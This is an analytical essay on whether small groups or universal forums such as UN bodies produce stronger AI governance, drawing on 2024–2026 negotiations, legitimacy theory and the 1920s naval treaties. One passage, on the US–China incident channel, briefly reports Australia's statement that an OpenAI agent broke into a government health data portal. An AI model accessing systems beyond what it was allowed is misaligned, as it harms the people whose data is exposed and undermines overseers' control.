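If fewer members meant stronger terms, a group of two should have the strongest. The table lists the small groups and the Friends Group by size.

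| Group | Members | United States | China | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue (2026) | 2 | Yes | Yes | Hold talks and warn each other of serious incidents |
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | 7 states and the EU | Yes | No | Promote a voluntary code for developers |
| Network of institutes (2024) | 9 states and the EU | Yes | No | Test models and compare methods |
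| Call for Control (2026) | 20 states and the Commission at launch | No | No | Called for testing, standards and a possible institution |
| Friends Group (2024) | 66 countries and regions (March 2026) | Yes | No | Support the spirit of the Hiroshima Process |

The terms do not get steadily weaker down the table. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power, but they agreed on very little.

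In September 2026, around Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit itself ended without a formal agreement on AI. The two governments had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, which produced no joint statement.

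To set up an AI incident channel, the US and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the channel. As of 17 November, no public statement had identified those staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

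Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share best practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he announced a different result, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

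The leaders discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks due by then. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention neither such talks nor any progress on the incident channel.

Even the military agreement is unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The 2026 promise covers more kinds of military action but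 is easier to deny.

Rivalry explains these weak terms better than group size does. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. A group of only the two main rivals has high coverage because of who its members are, but their rivalry also makes them among the least willing to restrain themselves or let each other inspect anything.

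A channel between the United States and China would also leave out other governments affected by AI incidents. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's health data portals, but the channel would not entitle Australia to a warning about such an incident. Australia signed the Call for Control, which favours shared reporting, but the United States, where OpenAI is based, did not.

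## What has the United Nations obtained with every state in the room?

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can create new bodies and instruct UN staff, but it can only make recommendations to governments. It adopts many resolutions without a vote, which means that no state asked for one, though some may have disliked the text and kept quiet. The four main UN texts on civilian AI all passed without a vote, and states voted only on the appointment of a scientific panel.

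| Decision | Date | Vote | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, led by the United States | 21 Mar 2024 | None | Encourages states to develop rules for AI |
| Resolution 78/311, led by China | 1 Jul 2024 | None | Supports help for developing countries |
| Global Digital Compact | 22 Sep 2024 | None | Commits the UN to a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 Aug 2025 | None | Creates both and sets their rules |
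| Appointment of the panel | Feb 2026 | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Appoints 40 experts |

None of these decisions requires a government to pass a law or a company to test a model. The most binding duties apply to the UN itself and to candidates for the panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest.

### The texts of 2024

The American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), had more than 120 backers, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. It encourages states to develop and support "regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks" for AI. A government could follow that advice by passing almost any AI law, or by continuing to work on one.

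China's resolution concentrated on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries get the skills and computing power they lack. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The passage reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* refers to the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so a country that owns the technology can refuse. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role but also attacked a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The two rivals could support each other's resolutions because neither required them to change such policies.

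António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened an advisory body of experts in 2023. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, counted the countries that other AI forums had left out and proposed two permanent bodies, a scientific panel and a universal dialogue, according to the UN's page about the panel. The experts could propose whatever they agreed on among themselves, because the report committed no government.

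Governments took up both ideas within days in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment to protect states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. So the least willing state can't always block an agreement at the UN. But Russia was easier to override because the text imposed no legal duty on it, and the Compact left the powers of the panel and the Dialogue to later talks.

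### What changed between the drafts of 2025

Those talks began in January 2025 under the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. The successive drafts show what states considered and gave up.

| Text | Date in 2025 | Scientific panel | Outcome of the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper | 28 Feb | Independent experts who also give early warnings | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft | 19 Mar | 20 experts chosen by the secretary-general and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | Co-chairs' summary |
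| Revision 1 | 15 May | 40 members chosen by an independent committee | Summary, and a declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Revision 2 | 4 Jun | 40 members proposed by the secretary-general and appointed by the Assembly | Summary, and a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Revision 3 | 24 Jun | As in revision 2 | Summary, and an Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4 | 17 Jul | As in revision 2 | Summary, and a declaration negotiated by governments |
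| Adopted text | 26 Aug | As in revision 2 | Summary, and consultations on "common understandings" |

The zero draft provided only for a summary as the outcome of the Dialogue. The most ambitious plan was the Assembly resolution in revision 3, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes as a contentious point in the negotiations. States dropped that resolution, but the adopted text still offers slightly more than the zero draft. The resolution would have been only a recommendation, so states gave up political weight and a deadline, but no legal duty.

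The last change, made after the ambassadors thought they had finished, removed the requirement that governments negotiate a declaration. Instead, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue would consult governments on "common understandings" of no specified form. In a letter of 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) had put revision 4 under a silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless a state objects by a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted a different text five weeks later, so at least one state had probably objected.

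The panel lost more than the Dialogue did. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed that the panel's experts do horizon scanning, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start research on gaps in countries' capacity. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, Revision 1 also proposed a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), includes neither the plenary nor those functions. Under it, the panel analyses existing research and issues one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel cannot tell governments how to respond to the dangers it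 describes.

The resolution also gives the panel no right to demand information from developers. Its members must rely largely on what companies and researchers choose to disclose, but some of the most important evidence about a new model may be available only to the company that built it.

Business groups had asked for narrow terms of this kind. In its response to the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) wanted the panel to summarise existing knowledge and do no new research. It also supported non-binding outcomes, so that the Dialogue would not turn into a negotiation over wording. Some campaigners were wary of negotiated texts for another reason. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the human rights group Global Partners Digital urged the Dialogue to avoid outcomes that governments negotiated alone, because other participants would have little say in them.

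### Leaving out military AI

The restriction of scope to civilian AI grew firmer with each draft. The elements paper did not mention it. Revision 2, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), noted only that the Compact dealt with the "non-military domain". Revision 3 applied the restriction to the resolution itself, and revision 4 extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

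Limiting the forum to non-military AI made it safer for states with military AI programmes, which could join without having to discuss them. The General Assembly deals with military AI separately, as in a December 2024 resolution led by the Netherlands and South Korea. But military and civilian uses are hard to separate in general-purpose models. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or an army attack an enemy's. Global Partners Digital warned that the limit could exclude many systems that have both uses.

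The UN could not choose which states took part, so it narrowed the subject they discussed. The hosts of the Washington conference had invited states to suit the subject, at least for the naval talks.

### What developing countries gained

Wide membership also strengthened parts of the resolution. In June 2025 the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, said it could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital. The bloc wanted more help for poorer countries and a leading role for governments. In revision 2, the Dialogue's agenda covered help for poorer countries only with the phrase "capacity gaps". Revision 3 expanded this into a passage on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, and added open-source software and open models as a separate topic.

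The rules for panel members became stricter too. Revision 2 only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while revision 3 required them to. The final text allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. The United States and China can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats between them, although they dominate AI computing power.

Most of the gains for developing countries are still only topics for discussion. The secretary-general must support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", and the resolution only encourages governments and companies to donate. A proposed UN fund for AI might change that, but in July 2026 Assembly president Annalena Baerbock said it was too early to discuss figures.

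### The vote on the panel

The United States could have called for a vote on the AI resolution in August 2025, but it let the resolution pass without one. At the same meeting, it did cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

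But six months later, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe voted in favour, as did Russia and China. According to the United Nations record, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote.

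The 117 votes in favour came from about 61% of the UN's members. Nearly every state that took part voted in favour, but another 72 did not vote.

To reach consensus, negotiators had made the panel advisory, kept it away from military matters and removed any power to prescribe policy. The United States still opposed it in the vote. The concessions had kept Washington silent for six months but had not won its lasting support. At around the same time, the US government told the New Delhi summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI.

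The United States could not block the appointments to the panel, because the Assembly decides by majority when states vote. In principle, the other members could adopt a much stronger resolution the same way. But it would still be only a recommendation, with no power to bind American companies, and the government best placed to apply it to most frontier developers would have voted against it.

### Two days in Geneva

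The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired it with Egriselda López of El Salvador, said it had attracted representatives of 170 countries, more than 4,000 participants and over 1,500 written submissions, as Donmez (2026) reported for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The resolution allows at most two days. If each of 170 countries had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken just over 14 hours and left little time for replies.

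Before the meeting, the UN had asked governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups what the Dialogue should discuss. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to IT-Online, a South African technology site. Anyone could submit, so the results are not a representative survey, but they fit the shift from safety towards access in the AI summits' agendas.

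The official statements also show a split over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, or in those of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so a country may support stronger language than its bloc will accept. EJIL: Talk! found more common ground on access to AI and suggested that this subject could produce actual commitments.

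Under the resolution, the co-chairs are responsible for drafting a summary of the discussion in Geneva. Nobody there had to agree on a text, and the summary does not commit the states that took part. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, when its co-chairs must also hold the consultations on common understandings.

At the AI for Good summit in Geneva that week, Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, said that agreement among the 193 members was "not only not easy, but this is also almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). On the protection of children, she told reporters that countries did not have to wait for a global structure and could act in coalitions first.

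Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, was equally doubtful. According to Stokel-Walker, he thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

Some officials hope that technical standards can achieve part of what a treaty would. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and its supporters are turning it into a testing system. Governments can write a standard into law and buyers can insist on it, so it may affect companies even without a treaty. However, the people who write standards are mostly those with the staff and expertise to attend technical meetings, so a few countries can have most of the influence over a process that is formally open to many. A Chinese state-backed academy, for example, leads the work on testing.

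The ITU also launched a commission in Geneva to widen access to AI and build trust. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Neither the American nor the Chinese government takes part, and critics complained in an open letter that the commission had no members from civil society or universities. It is an exclusive group inside a universal organisation, but it cannot make rules.

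### Fifteen states in the Security Council

The UN Security Council is a small body that can make binding decisions. It has fifteen members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. It deals with international peace and security, so it can discuss the military uses of AI, which the Dialogue has to leave out.

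In 2004 the Security Council ordered every state to have laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most states had no vote on that decision, but it bound all of them. The Council can therefore negotiate among a few states, as the naval conferences did, and still bind as many states as a universal treaty.

It has not yet done so for AI. The Council first met on AI in 2023 and met again in 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. France called a further meeting for 23 September 2026, during the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and co-chair of the UN panel. Bengio told the members that they faced a threat "that none can contain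 alone".

Amodei made the most specific proposals. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents. The ban would require little of the permanent members, since all five have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. Testing and verification would demand much more, because governments would have to open their developers to some form of inspection.

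The permanent members disagreed about whether to have such rules. Britain and France wanted governments to set them, and Fu called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator. He argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a Hungarian report. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

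Press reports describe speeches but no decision, so the Security Council, with fifteen members and only five vetoes, got no further towards binding rules than the full UN membership had. Because the United States opposed such rules, a smaller body could have produced them only if it left the United States out.

### The case for evidence and a regular meeting

Kratsios's argument is also a reason to have the scientific panel. If governments do not understand AI well enough to regulate it, they need a reliable account of what it can do. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, draw on experience in nuclear proliferation, aviation and climate change to argue that countries need a common understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. On this view, a universal body should be judged by whether it improves later negotiations, rather than by the commitments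 it obtains now.

Climate policy suggests that shared evidence can help states reach an agreement without making it strong. The UN's climate panel, which also avoids prescribing policy, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

A small forum could also produce the evidence. The Bletchley summit commissioned an international report on AI safety, which Bengio chairs as well. The UN panel's advantage is that the Assembly appointed it. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and include experts from every region. A government without its own AI specialists may trust their findings more easily than a report commissioned by a country that sells the technology.

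Speed is a greater problem. The panel published a preliminary report a week before the Geneva meeting and warned that existing safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also warned that the evidence policymakers need may arrive too late to act on, as Stokel-Walker notes. An annual report is poorly suited to a technology that can change substantially between editions, although the panel may add thematic briefs.

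A more practical argument for a regular meeting is that work on a subject can continue from year to year. At the AI summits, it can stop when the host changes, as happened with the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. The Dialogue has a fixed list of topics and meets every year, so a government that raises a question in Geneva can return to it in New York. More than 500 of the written submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

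The future of the panel and the Dialogue beyond 2027 is uncertain. Under the resolution, the Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms when it reviews the Compact that year. The United States could call for another vote, but the vote on the panel's members suggests it would struggle to win.

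## Does wide membership make the rules more legitimate?

Almost every state that voted on the UN's AI panel approved its members, but the United States, which has authority over most frontier developers, did not. How this affects the panel's legitimacy depends on whether "legitimate" means accepted or justified. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call the first sociological legitimacy and the second normative legitimacy. The American vote shows that the panel lacks full acceptance. It is weak evidence about whether the panel has a right to advise governments, because a government can reject a body for bad reasons.

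The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew another distinction when writing about the EU. According to Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, he argued that the EU could earn legitimacy either from participation by the people or from solving problems for them. Researchers call these input and output legitimacy. Combining the two distinctions gives four separate questions about any forum:

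| | Participation (input) | Results (output) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Do people believe they had a fair say? | Do people believe the rules work? |
| Justified | Did they have a fair say? | Do the rules work well enough to deserve support? |

Wide membership gives more governments a say, so it can directly improve the answers in the first column. It improves those in the second column only if rules work better when more states have agreed to them.

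### Why consent is not enough

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest argument for universal forums, which is that rules are legitimate if every state consents to them. They argue that a government that abuses its own citizens lacks legitimacy and so cannot confer it by consenting, and that requiring every state's consent would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. Defenders of this requirement reply that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that weak states usually have more to fear from what strong states do outside institutions than from strong states dominating those institutions.

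Counting only the consent of democracies would be better, but still not enough. Staying out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) would hurt a poor democracy so much that its consent is not fully voluntary. Democratic governments also answer to their own voters and tend to neglect foreigners whom their decisions affect. Global democracy would solve that problem in theory, but no worldwide political community exists that could run it.

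Buchanan and Keohane propose what they call the Complex Standard instead:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, does roughly as well as any feasible alternative, and keeps to its own procedures and goals.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge it and to challenge its aims.

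The Complex Standard does not require any particular number of members, so a small body could meet it by justifying its decisions in public, while a universal body that achieved nothing could fail it. The G7's reporting system began in an exclusive group, but it does fairly well on the standard's third point because the OECD publishes the companies' answers.

The standard has two limits here. Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for institutions that make rules and attach consequences to breaking them, and none of the AI forums does this. A forum that only publishes a summary of its discussions needs much less legitimacy than one that could stop a company from releasing a model. Buchanan and Keohane also treat most of the criteria as matters of degree, so the standard cannot rank a fair forum that achieves little against a closed one that achieves a lot.

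### How closed clubs lost acceptance

After the Second World War, ministers from a few rich countries ran much of the world's cooperation on trade and money. In *Between Centralization and Fragmentation* (2001), Joseph Nye and Robert Keohane call this the club model. It worked partly because the public hardly noticed these institutions. They became controversial as they grew more important and their members more diverse. Protesters disrupted the WTO's meeting in Seattle in November 1999 and demonstrated against the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington the following April.

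This history doesn't show that admitting more states brings acceptance, though people often cite it as a warning against closed groups. The WTO already had 135 members at the time of the Seattle protests, and many of the protesters came from rich countries that had belonged from the start. Nye and Keohane put more weight on the lack of politicians who could connect these organisations to voters at home, and admitting more states would not have provided such politicians.

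Delegates from poorer countries had a different complaint in Seattle. Their countries belonged to the WTO, but a few governments did much of the bargaining in private meetings that most members weren't invited to.

### The case for inviting poorer countries

The UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It found that 118 countries, about 61% of UN members and mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of them, while every G7 country belonged to all of them. The count excludes forums open to all countries, such as UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, whose members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. It also predates the New Delhi summit and the Global Dialogue.

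Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sumaya Nur Adan argued for wider invitations in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. She first explains why rich countries prefer to talk among themselves. Her reasons include that agreement is easier and that few countries have leading developers. She adds that rules that begin in a small group can spread, as the EU's data protection law did. A minimum tax on companies, which governments first discussed in the OECD and the G20, eventually won the support of more than 130 countries.

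Adan thinks policymakers underrate the arguments for wide membership. Her main argument is that AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, so rules will eventually need the cooperation of countries that have no frontier developer today. On some subjects, one country that doesn't cooperate could be enough to defeat the rules. For example, if one country allows the publication of AI tools that help design biological weapons, people everywhere can use them. Governments that take part early are also more likely to stay committed, and they can object to wording that would make it harder for others to join later.

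She adds that excluded countries may turn to a rival group, and mentions China's plans to work on AI with the BRICS countries. Poorer countries also have expertise that rich ones lack, for example from labelling the data that developers use. Finally, AI products affect people everywhere, so it is unfair to leave most countries out of decisions about them. This argument would hold even if including those countries brought no practical benefit.

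The minimum tax is a weaker precedent for starting small than it first appears. Kenya and Nigeria refused to join the 2021 deal. African governments then took the issue to the UN, where a General Assembly committee voted 125 to 48 in November 2023 to begin work on a tax convention. Most rich countries voted against. Many governments that had supported the OECD's rules still wanted a forum in which they had more control, much as Adan would expect.

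Her precedents are also open to question. She suggests that two agreements, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods, failed because rich countries created mistrust by negotiating them without other countries. But opposition from within the group was decisive in both cases. The investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France, a member of the OECD, withdrew. The European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 by 478 votes to 39, after protests across Europe. Both cases are better evidence for consulting the public at home than for inviting more governments.

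One case partly tests the argument about rival groups. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, although it had already joined the Bletchley Declaration and the UN had agreed to hold a dialogue open to every state. Inclusion did not remove China's interest in founding a rival organisation, though it may make such an organisation less appealing to other countries.

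### What the public says about membership

Survey experiments can test whether people prefer inclusive institutions. Researchers describe an institution or agreement differently to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in 2016. Some respondents first read one favourable sentence about how the UN or the IMF works, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

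| What respondents read about the organisation | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| It improves democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| It takes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| It works openly | 0.43 |
| It shares benefits equally | 0.38 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| It gives countries an equal say | 0.26 |

An equal say, the quality closest to inclusive membership, had the smallest effect. All six effects are statistically significant when Dellmuth and colleagues combine security, climate and economic questions, but the effect of an equal say is not significant in any of the three areas alone. Openness raised confidence by two-thirds more than an equal say did, and an exclusive group can become more open without admitting new members. The experiment tests membership only indirectly, because the UN and the IMF already include nearly every state and respondents were not choosing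 between a universal body and a small one.

Experiments on climate policy come closer to that choice. Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, tested support for small climate clubs with representative samples in the United States and India. The clubs tended to get low support on their own, but became more popular if members received special benefits and outsiders faced sanctions. A club may therefore gain acceptance at home by treating non-members more harshly.

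Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and found more support for agreements that included more countries. In an early estimate from this kind of experiment, people were about 20% more likely to support an agreement among 80 countries than one among 20, and going from 80 to 160 added about another 10%. Respondents seemed to think wide agreements were fairer and more effective, so part of the effect concerns expected results rather than the right to take part.

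For *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout surveyed 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and Britain in April 2019 about a national carbon tax. According to ECONtribute, the German research group to which Bechtel belongs, the survey found that people are more willing to bear the costs of climate policy if other countries contribute too. People who think this way would have little reason to value a member that signs but does nothing.

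The public also may not mind exclusion much. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024) reports experiments with around 42,000 people in 17 countries, most of whom did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. Scholars and campaigners may care more about the subject than most citizens do, although campaigners can make a quiet public angry, as they did in Seattle.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between different ways of regulating AI. Respondents generally preferred international to national rules, and public authority to self-regulation by companies. Their preference for international rules was modest for AI in policing and the workplace but stronger for military AI. The UN Dialogue, the most inclusive forum, has to leave military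 AI out. A preference for international rules doesn't show whether people would rather have them from the G7 or from 193 states.

### Do included states carry out more of what they agree?

Acceptance would matter more to a host if it led governments to keep their promises. In *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) asked 978 officials from 35 international bodies, who work with governments every day, how far the members of an imaginary organisation would comply with its rules. In some versions of the organisation all members could take part in decisions, and in others a few powerful states dominated.

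Letting all members take part raised expected compliance by 0.145 on a scale from −2 to 2, equivalent to about seven in every hundred officials changing their answer from "barely comply" to "comply". Replacing public criticism of offenders with economic sanctions had a similar effect, 0.170, and the difference is too small to mean much. Stronger monitoring and outside expertise had no clear effect.

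The survey by Tokhi and colleagues measured opinions about an imaginary organisation rather than what states did, and only 8.4% of the invited officials took part. International officials may also like to believe that fair procedures work. The question was about influence among existing members, so the result supports giving members a real say more than adding members.

Japan and France helped negotiate the Washington naval ratios and still resented them. Taking part let them bargain, but it could not make an unequal result acceptable to people at home who thought their country deserved more.

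### A seat without influence

Stokel-Walker reports that at the AI for Good summit in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". In her reply, she said of the UN that "we would never be able to build this again".

A government with little power in a forum can still benefit from attending, because it hears what others plan, can put its objections on record and may find allies. The host also benefits, because it can call the result global. But if the newcomers had no chance to change the text, their presence makes it look more legitimate without making it so. At New Delhi the security clause was settled before the list of endorsers was filled in, so most of the 86 countries endorsed wording they probably had little part in writing.

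Inviting more governments also does not help people whose governments ignore them. More than 100 organisations and prominent individuals sent Rishi Sunak an open letter before the Bletchley summit, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Britain's Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups coordinated it. The signatories included Amnesty International and the International Trade Union Confederation, whose member unions represent 191 million workers.

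They objected that the summit was a closed event about remote dangers, and that companies building frontier models were helping to shape the rules for them. They wanted to discuss harms people already faced, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being unfairly refused a loan.

Britain had invited some academic and civil society groups, but the signatories complained that it had left out the workers and communities that AI affects most. Britain could reply that a meeting about catastrophic risks needed specialists in those risks, but the signatories also disputed the choice of subject. A host that chooses both the subject and the guests can leave out people who would object to the subject.

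Critics of the AI for Good commission made a similar complaint in a 2026 letter, writing that state and corporate perspectives alone should not shape AI governance. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people hear first when AI harms those people. Access Now, a digital rights group, planned a rival meeting called "Not AI for Good".

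Buchanan and Keohane offer a more general reason to value outside groups. Officials know more about their institution than anyone outside it. But if many groups each collect part of the evidence, officials cannot predict when someone will combine it, so they have a reason to behave well. On this argument, such groups need information more than seats. A group that joins a commission may even become less willing to criticise it.

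### When a new member lowers acceptance

Some people trust a forum less because of whom it admits. Liz Truss wanted Britain to withdraw China's invitation to the Bletchley summit, while James Cleverly thought China needed to be there. A host cannot satisfy both sides, and which side matters more depends on whose cooperation the rules require.

Buchanan and Keohane mention a case in which an institution's membership badly damaged it. The UN Commission on Human Rights was supposed to judge governments' human rights records, but its own members included notorious abusers, and Libya chaired it in 2003. In 2006 the General Assembly replaced it with a Human Rights Council that had 47 members instead of 53. A forum on AI safety could face the same problem if a government that concealed serious incidents had a leading role in collecting reports of them.

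RIFS (2026), a sustainability research institute in Potsdam, says that as climate clubs grow, they become more representative but also take in more diverse interests and make decisions more slowly. Growth can also reduce a forum's legitimacy if the new members reject its purpose, as in the human rights case.

### Whose acceptance the naval treaties needed

The naval powers did not need most states to accept their rules, since few others could build a battleship. Soviet Russia's protest did not stop the Washington treaties from taking effect. The United States, as host, needed the consent of its own Senate more than that of the excluded states, because a treaty required two-thirds of the Senate's votes.

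The Senate had refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and again in 1920. President Woodrow Wilson had taken no senator to the Paris peace conference. Harding avoided that mistake by appointing two senators as delegates, the Republican leader Henry Cabot Lodge and the Democratic leader Oscar Underwood. He also appointed a 21-person advisory committee that included four women and Samuel Gompers, the head of the American Federation of Labor. In 2023 the federation's successor, the AFL-CIO, signed the letter to complain that workers had been shut out of Bletchley.

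Hughes also used publicity. At the opening session in November 1921, in front of reporters and members of Congress, he named the ships the United States was prepared to scrap and those he wanted Britain and Japan to give up. Any government that refused would then have had to explain itself to voters who wanted lower taxes. The detailed bargaining took place in private. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by David Stasavage that suggests why this combination can work: negotiators who bargain in public tend to take aggressive positions, which makes failure more likely.

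The Senate's votes show what American politicians were willing to accept:

| Treaty | Signatories | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Power Treaty (1922) | 4 | 67 | 27 |
| Five-Power Treaty (1922) | 5 | 74 | 1 |
| Submarine and gas treaty (1922) | 5 | 72 | 0 |
| Nine-Power Treaty (1922) | 9 | 66 | 0 |
| London Naval Treaty (1930) | 5 | 58 | 9 |

In 1922 the Four-Power Treaty, which had the fewest signatories of the three main Washington Conference treaties, met the most opposition in the Senate. It would have failed if five of its supporters had voted the other way. Twelve Democrats voted for it, so the presence of Oscar Underwood, a Democratic senator, on the delegation may have been decisive. Opponents feared an alliance and disliked that a few delegates had negotiated the treaty in secret, but they were not asking for more members. William Borah, who had called for a naval conference,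 voted against the treaty.

The Five-Power Treaty required far more of the United States, yet only one senator voted against it. Senators could see which ships the country would give up, what the other powers would give up in return and how much money the country would save. Their approval had little to do with how many states took part in the negotiations, which excluded nearly all the world's governments.

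The naval limits also needed support outside legislatures. The Japanese government, whose party had just won an election, accepted the 1930 treaty, but many naval officers never did. A government can order its navy to obey a treaty, but the navy's anger may bring the government down. Most of the people who could undo the limits were inside the countries that had signed, so inviting more countries would not have won them over.
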